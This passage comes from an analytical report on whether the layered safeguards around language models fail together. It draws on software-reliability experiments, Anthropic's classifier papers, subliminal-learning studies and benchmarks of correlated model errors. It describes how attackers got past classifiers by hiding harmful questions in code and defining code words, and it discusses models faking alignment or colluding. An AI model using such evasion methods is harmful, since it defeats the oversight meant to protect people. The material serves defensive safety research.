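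Nogueira and colleagues also found a stronger correlation on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Part of the increase may come from the number of tests, because their measure tends to rise with it and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. When they read the faulty programs, they found that different failures could come from the same misunderstanding. For one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on the same bad shortcut.

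Most of the twelve models were small or already old, and the largest frontier models were not included, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would do. They are still consistent with the coding-agent experiment's finding that using a different model or language does not guarantee different failures.

### How much did three programs help?

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed.

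A program picked at random already had a 56% chance of never failing, and a majority vote of three raised that to 68%. The mean number of failures fell further, but one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the original 387.44, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting helps much less with the circle mistake, because two of the three programs may share it.

The students' programs gained far more from voting. The counts in the two papers give these averages per million inputs:

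| | Students' programs, 1986 | AI agents' programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three fails | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three fails, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| All three fail | 1.1 | 20 |

Individually, the agents' programs failed about half as often as the students' programs. In groups of three, they failed more than three times as often as the students', because so many of them failed on the same inputs. A developer who compared only individual programs would therefore have chosen the worse group.

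### From programs to safeguards

In a safeguard stack with a veto rule, any one safeguard can block an output, so the closest figure is the rate at which all three programs fail. For the students' programs, that was about one input in a million, roughly one-thirtieth of the rate at which a majority vote failed. The A310 and the Swedish railways used a similar rule, under which one correct program was enough to stop the system. The drawback was also similar, because a single faulty program could turn a signal red for no reason.

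The analogy to safeguards isn't exact. Both missile experiments counted an error as a failure without separating cases where a program wrongly reported a condition as met from cases where it wrongly reported it as unmet. That difference matters for safeguards, where the first error might be a false refusal and the second a miss. The launch program also had one correct answer for almost every input, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a request is harmful. Unclear instructions may therefore cause more shared mistakes in safeguards than they did in either experiment.

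A bigger limitation is that the test used random inputs. The agents' programs shared 419 bad inputs in a million, which would rarely come up by chance, but someone who understood the circle mistake could send only inputs of that kind. On those 419 inputs, a single program picked at random fails 37.5% of the time. A majority vote of three hardly helps, since it fails 31% of the time, but a veto still helps a great deal, since all three programs fail together only 4.7% of the time.

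Random tests can also miss a weakness. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes maps of the inputs that made some of the students' programs fail. Researchers varied two of the radar coordinates in tiny steps and kept the others fixed. The failing inputs formed solid patches, with no correct results inside, and one patch was billions of times larger than another. A million random inputs could easily miss the smaller patch, but an attacker who found a single point in it could make small changes and keep getting failures. Requests in ordinary language have no such coordinates, though an attacker can do much the same by rewording a request that has already worked.

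The students' programs all received the same radar points and had to calculate the same results. Safeguard layers that examine different things may therefore be more likely than those programs to fail independently. But two layers can start from the same base model, while each student worked through the problem separately.

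## What do the layers of an AI safeguard have in common?

The layers around a language model can share a base model, training examples, a written policy and even the protected model's activations. A weakness in any of these could make several layers miss the same request, though two layers with a common origin may still miss different requests. Developers disclose in their papers some of what the layers share, but much less about whether the layers fail together.

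### Where Anthropic's classifiers come from

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first system. They invited outsiders to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. They had fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so all three networks had the same origin. A later version guarded an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller and costs less to run.

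The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe on that model and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also tested a version for Claude Opus 4 that used two classifiers and no probe. The larger classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one came from a model Anthropic describes only as "an internal model".

| Layer | Protected model | Network behind the layer | What the layer shares with the protected model | What Anthropic leaves open |
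|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers, 2025 prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same original network | Whether training began from the pretrained network or the finished assistant |
| Both classifiers, later 2025 version | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku | The developer | How much the pretraining data overlap |
| Smaller classifier, two-classifier version | Claude Opus 4 | An internal model | The developer | Which model it is |
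| Probe, production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None of its own | All the activations it reads | Which model, if any, labeled its training examples |
| Classifier, production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The developer | How much the pretraining data overlap |
| Refusal training, all versions | Each of the above | The protected model | Everything | How its rules compare with the classifiers' policy |

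The names alone don't show how closely two Claude models are related. Haiku and Sonnet differ in size, so neither is a simple copy of the other, but a developer can pretrain two models on much of the same text or use one to help train the other.

### A shared base model

Suppose a base model has learned to treat anything written like an old cookbook as harmless, because almost all such text in its pretraining data was harmless. Examples of poisons disguised as recipes can correct this in the assistant during refusal training, and in the classifier during classifier training. If neither training set includes such examples, both models may still treat a poison recipe written in that style as harmless, and it will get past both.

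Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that a classifier keeps traces of its network's earlier training. They started with three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained each into a classifier on the same data. One was the pretrained network, one had learned to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one had further training to help with any request, even a harmful one. The pretrained network produced the best classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think that harmlessness training gives a model its own idea of harm, which interferes with learning the classifier's policy. For example, the model may have learned that all discussion of explosives is harmful, while the policy covers only chemical weapons. The experiment measured how many attacks each classifier caught but not which ones, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers missed the same attacks.

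A shared base model also has an advantage. A breach can happen only if the protected model understands the request well enough to answer it. A classifier from the same base model probably knows the same languages, ciphers and chemistry, so it should be able to understand the request too, while a smaller classifier may not. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false refusals. Their Haiku classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one, which suggests that they didn't understand the harder chemistry.

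A small classifier unrelated to the model may therefore miss more requests than a large related one, but fewer of the requests that the model also misses. Which classifier is worse depends on how often each one misses the same requests as the model's refusal training, and neither of Anthropic's papers reports that figure.

### Shared examples and labels

Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's constitution to produce artificial training examples. They gave the rules to a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer requests without refusing, and had it write harmful and harmless requests along with answers to them. A second model removed any refusals. The team then created more examples by translating and rewording these and by adding known jailbreaks. They note that the labeled data could also train a probe.

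If the helpful-only model never generates a certain kind of request, the layers trained on its output will have no examples of it to learn from. Filtering refusals out of that output could create a similar gap. Sharma and colleagues observed that even helpful-only models occasionally refuse. If those refusals cluster around one topic, the classifiers will have few examples of that topic.

The classifiers can still generalize beyond their training examples. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, and the guarded system blocked more than 95% of them. But the same team had collected those techniques, so the test doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody on the team had considered.

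Labels can carry mistakes from one layer to another even more directly. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a guard classifier fine-tuned from the same model. The probe therefore shared a network with the protected model and learned from a classifier built from that model. If the classifier gave a harmful exchange a low score, the probe learned to do the same. Anthropic found that labels from its ordinary data pipeline worked about as well, but two probes with the same average performance can make different mistakes.

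A shared weakness may also affect the test meant to reveal it. Anthropic uses language models to write the scoring guides for attacks and to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge has the same blind spot as the layers, it may score a real breach as harmless.

### One written policy

A gap in the written policy affects every layer that follows the policy, however different the layers are otherwise. In the beta-factor model, the gap is a common cause of failure, and adding more layers that follow the same policy can't remove it.

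Sharma and colleagues published the policy for their chemical-weapons classifiers. One part lists harmful topics, such as producing or stabilizing a chemical weapon. Another lists topics that the classifiers should allow, and some of these are plainly dangerous, including ransomware, homemade guns and assassinations. The list of allowed topics was meant to teach the classifiers the exact limits of what they should block. It seems to have worked, because adding data from this list improved detection by more than 40%. But both classifiers are supposed to let a request for ransomware through, so unless the developer has added other safeguards, only the model's refusal training can stop it.

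This division of labor is deliberate, but it shows why counting layers can mislead. A system with an input classifier, an output classifier and refusal training has three layers against chemical weapons but only one against ransomware. An accidental omission would have the same effect, but the developer wouldn't know about it.

Refusal training may follow broader rules than the classifiers do. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the conflict over explosives made their classifiers worse, but it could improve the stack as a whole, because a model trained on a broader definition of harm may refuse requests that the classifiers' policy doesn't cover. Layers can also check for different things. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier in OpenAI's system for GPT-5 only determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a more thorough check follows if it is. Someone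 who falsely claims to be writing a novel might hide their purpose, but the conversation could still be recognizable as being about biology.

### Probes that read the protected model

A probe shares more with the protected model than any other added layer does. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculate the probability of harm from a weighted sum:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

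Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Anthropic also averages the sums over several neighboring words, so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

If a disguised request produces nearly the same activations as a harmless one, no choice of w in the formula will let the probe separate them. The model's refusals depend on the same activations, so a disguise that changes the activations enough may defeat both the refusal training and the probe.

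But the probe may also catch requests that the refusal training misses. To write a working recipe for a nerve agent, the model has to represent the real chemistry, whatever story surrounds it. Its activations may therefore still contain signs of harm even when it complies because another instruction in the prompt had more influence on its behavior.

Anthropic compared its probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less closely with those of the better external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. This supports Anthropic's claim that probes and external classifiers catch different things, but the correlation measures how similarly two layers rank all the exchanges, not how often both miss the same one. It also doesn't cover the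 probe and the refusal training, the two layers that share a network.

### Formats, languages and software

A layer can also fail because a request arrives in a form it hasn't learned to recognize. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that training a model to refuse successful attacks didn't reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. Anthropic later found attackers using code against its classifiers. The attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking program and asked the model to assemble and answer it. The input classifier didn't detect the question in the program.

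Other attackers had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that checks only the answer may not flag it, because the prompt defines the code words. Combining the two tricks defeats both classifiers, each in a different way, because neither checks the whole exchange.

Anthropic therefore replaced the input classifier with one that reads the prompt and the answer together, which roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. The disguises also give attackers less accurate answers, because the protected model has to think and write in an awkward format. On a set of difficult science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

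Languages could cause the same problem. Anthropic translates some of its training examples, but if it leaves out a language, every classifier trained on those examples has the same gap. The gap is dangerous only if the protected model can answer well in that language. A large model might be able to if it picked up a rare language in pretraining, while a smaller classifier might barely understand it.

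Layers also depend on the software that connects them. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, one participant seemed to have found an attack that worked on almost everything. In fact, a bug was letting up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

The routes so far involve gaps that a careful reader could in principle find in the policy or the training examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a route that such a reader would miss, which they called subliminal learning. A language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

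Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
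4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a student trained on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time.

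Cloud and colleagues reported that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Their theory offers a possible explanation. The instruction slightly changes how the teacher's network behaves, which leaves slight patterns in the numbers it generates. Training a student with the same starting network to imitate those numbers tends to change it in the same direction as the teacher, and that includes the preference for cats. In an unrelated network, the changes that reproduce the numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

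A guard classifier could acquire a blind spot this way if it learned from text written by a model with the same base. The trait it picked up would have to be something like a tendency to treat one kind of dangerous request as harmless. Developers couldn't remove the trait by deleting bad examples, because no single example would look bad.

In these experiments, the student learns to write like the teacher, whereas a classifier mainly learns to give a label. But Anthropic's 2025 output classifier did both. Its training minimized

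λ × (error in predicting the next word) + (error in predicting harm, added up over the text)

where λ sets the weight of the next-word term. The classifier therefore also learned to predict text that another model had written. Sharma and colleagues don't identify the helpful-only model that wrote it, so it is unclear whether the two had the same base. The experiments described here transferred preferences and skills but did not test for a safeguard's blind spots.

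### How much depends on the shared base model?

Several later experiments support the original finding. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, which are from a different model family, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers. They tested each direction with cats, dogs and tigers as the target animals. In four of the six cases, the student named the target animal less often after training, and the largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

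*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a similar result for a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student from the same base model learned from those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8% in the stronger of two setups. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student that had learned from an unmodified teacher.

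Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. They used sets of small open models that differ in only one or two respects, such as the random numbers in the network before pretraining or the order of the pretraining data. They trained many students under different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, they found:

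| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting network, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting network, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred between different models but was usually tiny. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, where the median increase was 2.5 points. Some cases were much larger, and one student with a different starting network and data order gained 61 points. A developer who uses an unrelated model to write training data can therefore expect less hidden transfer, but can't rule it out.

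One explanation for the exceptions is that any model can pick up some of the information. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the teacher's lists with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, though OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Ordinary prose can carry more information than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions. On closer inspection, people and language models could often find traces of the preference in those answers. Since guard classifiers learn from prose, this kind of leak may affect them more than the effect seen with numbers alone, and it doesn't require a shared base model.

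Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust enough to matter much. They found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small addition to a network and leaving the original unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition's rank, a number that determines its size, was in the middle of the range, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the prompt. They trained some student models with a prompt that called them ChatGPT. These models mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called them Qwen.

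Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. Training the whole network on the same 25,800 lists produced almost no effect, with only 3% of answers naming the cat, but the effect returned with much more data. Feng and colleagues' account seems more convincing, since Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training a whole network. But the effect's sensitivity to prompts is still a good reason to doubt that it carries over to safeguards, because a classifier usually receives text inside fixed instructions that differ from its teacher's prompt.

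### Seven training methods and seven ways to fail

Layers may also share weaknesses because their training methods rely on the same assumptions. Dung and Mai, whose example of ten safety techniques appeared earlier, compared seven methods for making AI systems safe. Learning from human feedback and learning from AI feedback are already familiar. The other five are:

- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor, such as an older model, provides the examples or judgments that train a more capable one.
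- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge rewards the winner.
- In representation engineering, developers find the activations that accompany a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result. The process then repeats.

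For each method, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would create a significant chance of failure. A "yes" in this version of their table means the method is vulnerable.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
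| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
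| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The condition about narrow training refers to emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models only to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated situations.

Learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share the same six vulnerabilities. Learning from human feedback has five of them. It avoids the sixth, collusion, only because people give the feedback, so there is no second AI system to collude with.

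These methods have so much in common because all three start with a pretrained model and adjust it by judging or demonstrating good answers. Anything harmful the model learned in pretraining may survive the adjustment. Dung and Mai cite evidence that emergent misalignment comes from "evil" characters that models learn to represent during pretraining. A model that fakes good behavior can get good marks from any supervisor who sees only its answers. All three methods also cover only a limited set of situations, so they rely on the model to behave well in the rest.

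They also need a supervisor who can recognize a good answer. People can't reliably judge work far beyond their own ability. AI feedback might keep up with more capable models, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that it works when the supervisor is much weaker than the model it trains. Weak-to-strong training was designed for weaker supervisors, but it relies on each generation to train the next, and a sudden jump in ability could leave too large a gap between the two.

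A developer who combines human and AI feedback hasn't added a safeguard layer, because both methods shape the same refusal training in the same network. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, which includes most guard classifiers, but suggested that it could be valuable because it works differently. A classifier outside the model doesn't depend on the model being aligned, although a person or model must still label its training examples correctly.

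The table records reasoned judgments, not measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and don't estimate how likely any condition is. Two methods with a "yes" in the same row may fail at very different points. For example, human feedback might stop working when models slightly surpass human experts, while debate might work for much longer. The table is useful for choosing which combinations to test, but not for calculating how correlated their failures are.

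### Where Dung and Mai's text and table disagree

Some entries also conflict with the explanations in Dung and Mai's text, both in the 2025 preprint and in the version published at a 2026 conference.

The table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion. But according to the text, the AI systems used in iterated amplification may be prone to deception, and systems working on different parts of a task may collude. A later passage names only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception, which again implies that iterated amplification is vulnerable. The text seems more likely to be right, since it gives a reason, while the table gives none.

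The table and the detailed analysis agree that, with representation engineering, good behavior in training might not carry over. Developers who train a model to suppress signs of deception may teach it to deceive more skillfully. The discussion section omits this weakness when it presents representation engineering as a good complement to debate. Debate has the same weakness, so the two methods would still share one important way to fail.

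The table and the text have a smaller conflict over Scientist AI. The table lists the effect of extreme or sudden gains in ability as unclear, but according to the text, such gains could make the method fail because even a chatbot without goals might manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

These corrections weaken Dung and Mai's recommendation of Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they call promising because the two have the fewest weaknesses. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, while representation engineering has two and is also much cheaper to use. The corrections don't change the columns for human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so the finding that these three share most of their weaknesses still holds.

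## Do related language models make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, because they have answer keys and hundreds of models have taken the same ones. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well resumes matched job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings.

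### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two good models agree on most exam questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so when two models both answer wrongly, they would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

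Some of this agreement arises because one model was built on another. Meta built Llama 3.2 90B Vision on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, so the two are nearly the same model. On Helm, they gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If a developer had one check the other and flagged every disagreement, this would catch only 3% of their joint errors.

The similarity between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 is harder to explain. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the exam. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A buyer who relied on the companies' names would have counted them as independent.

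To see what predicts agreement, Kim and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. Models of similar size agreed more often. The other main effects, in percentage points of extra agreement on joint errors, were:

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not available |
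| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The last row sums the effect of each model's accuracy and the extra effect when both are accurate. On Hugging Face, shared origins mattered more than accuracy, but on Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. The regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so these characteristics only roughly predict how similar two models' mistakes will be.

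The resume ratings gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. An applicant rejected by every firm resembles a harmful request that every layer misses. However, the comparison exaggerates the problem, because some applicants are a poor fit and sensible firms would all reject them.

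### How CAPA corrects for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead measures agreement across every question and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is calculated in three steps.

1. Find the observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability, so for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. If one model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the result is 0.42 + 0.12, or 54%. Average this over all questions.
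2. Find the agreement expected from independent models. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and let k be the number of options. Then:

   expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

   The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, if all wrong options are equally attractive.
3. Divide the excess by the largest excess possible:

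   CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree.

One pair of models can agree less often than another and still have a higher CAPA, because CAPA corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two strong models each get 90% of four-option questions right and give the same answer to 85% of them, while two weaker models each get 50% right and give the same answer to 60%. Independent models with the strong pair's accuracy would agree 81.3% of the time, so the strong pair's CAPA is (85 - 81.3) / (100 - 81.3), or 0.20. Independent models with the weak pair's accuracy would agree 33.3% of the time, so the weak pair's CAPA is (60 - 33.3) / (100 - 33.3), or 0.40, twice as high.

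CAPA equals the failure correlation φ when two guard classifiers judge only harmful requests, give definite yes-or-no answers and have equal miss rates. On exams the two measures can differ, because CAPA also depends on which wrong answer each model chose.

### Judges that favor similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. They compared each judge's scores with CAPA, which they calculated from a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

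Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

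Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as a judge and graded other models' exam answers against its own. Weaker models got credit for making the same mistakes as the judge, while models that did better than the judge lost marks for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An output classifier could fail in the same way if it relied on faulty knowledge of chemistry to decide whether a recipe was dangerous.

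Using several judges helps less than it would if they were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper on panels of models from different providers, found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Going beyond five judges brought almost no improvement.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheaper, faster type of judge confidently disagreed with the official label. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models matched that judge's answer. When such different judges agree against a label, though, the label may be wrong.

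### Do mistakes converge as models improve?

Goel and colleagues' most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a regression. If the trend continues, AI judges' blind spots will become more alike as human checking gets harder and developers rely more on those judges.

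A faulty answer key could produce part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and good models all give the true answer to those. Faulty questions would then make up 5% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of the exam, but 20% of the errors of a model marked wrong on 10%. Better models would therefore seem to share more mistakes even if their real mistakes were no more alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and every pair of models in the study shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

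The main challenge to the earlier results comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg was also one of the researchers behind the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. Jo and colleagues argue that both earlier studies compared models with too simple a picture of independence, in which every question is equally hard. They added difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

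probability of a right answer = Φ(a × s + d)

Here, s is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ turns the total into a probability. After accounting for these factors, most of the correlation on the same two leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs, applied to exams. If two layers miss the same request, it gets through whether they missed it because it is hard or because they inherited the same flaw. But the cause affects the remedy, because a model from another family may correct an inherited flaw but won't help much with a request that is hard for every model.

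The lower estimate isn't necessarily right either. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. They demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of program, that predicted people's incomes. The forests' errors seemed uncorrelated when the forests were analyzed alone, but turned out to be strongly correlated once they added other types of program that succeeded where the forests failed. The same thing happened when they started with only OpenAI's models on Helm and then added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

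Jo and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation is right for Helm. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that followed their developers and families more closely than their accuracy or best subjects, so shared origins do seem to have some effect.

Newer models also share mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They corrected for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They also measured how similar each pair's ordinary writing was, using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore failed together more often than expected by chance.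 The correction does not account for some questions being harder for all models, which may explain part of this remaining overlap.

There is little direct evidence on whether models are growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports agreement beyond chance of 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But the 2024 group had no frontier models and was mostly open, while the 2026 group was mostly closed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its type. Agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor, which suggests that some of the convergence is toward human judgment rather than shared mistakes. The trend is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how much of it would remain after properly correcting for question difficulty and faulty answer keys.

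### Forecasts from three companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the questions that all three got right with near certainty.

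Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise, and contrasts their correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. His measure can't support a claim that strong, because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which itself makes the errors correlate. If half of the events happened and two programs ignored the questions and each gave a random number between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, about the same as the models'.

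Skill reduces this built-in correlation, and the models were much better than random guessers, so some of the similarity is probably real. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

### From exam answers to harmful requests

None of these results measures how often two safeguards miss the same harmful request. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is useful for exams because the models can give different wrong answers. Two guard classifiers that both miss a request always agree, so this measure would be 100% for any pair, however rarely they missed the same request. *JuryProbe* (2026) is closer to the safeguard problem because it studies when several judges all accept the same false claim, but it concerns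 factual accuracy rather than harm.

Models may also agree less about harm than about exam questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often disagreed about the same output. They were fairly reliable on open violence but unreliable on subtler problems, such as unsafe financial advice. This disagreement doesn't prove that judges fail independently, because a lenient judge can disagree with a strict one about hundreds of borderline answers and still miss everything the strict one misses.

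Different methods can also produce similar safeguards. Goel and colleagues cite unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its inventors proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later research found that the two work in much the same way.

The most direct evidence on harm comes from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models, three from Google's Gemma family, two from Llama and two from Qwen. A language model then judged whether each answer went along with a malicious request. Individual models did so on 1.5% to 6.2% of prompts. Those rates make it possible to work out what independence would predict, assuming that only the 53% of prompts labeled malicious could lead to harm:

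| Models that answered harmfully | Prompts observed | Prompts expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 509 | About 1,250 |
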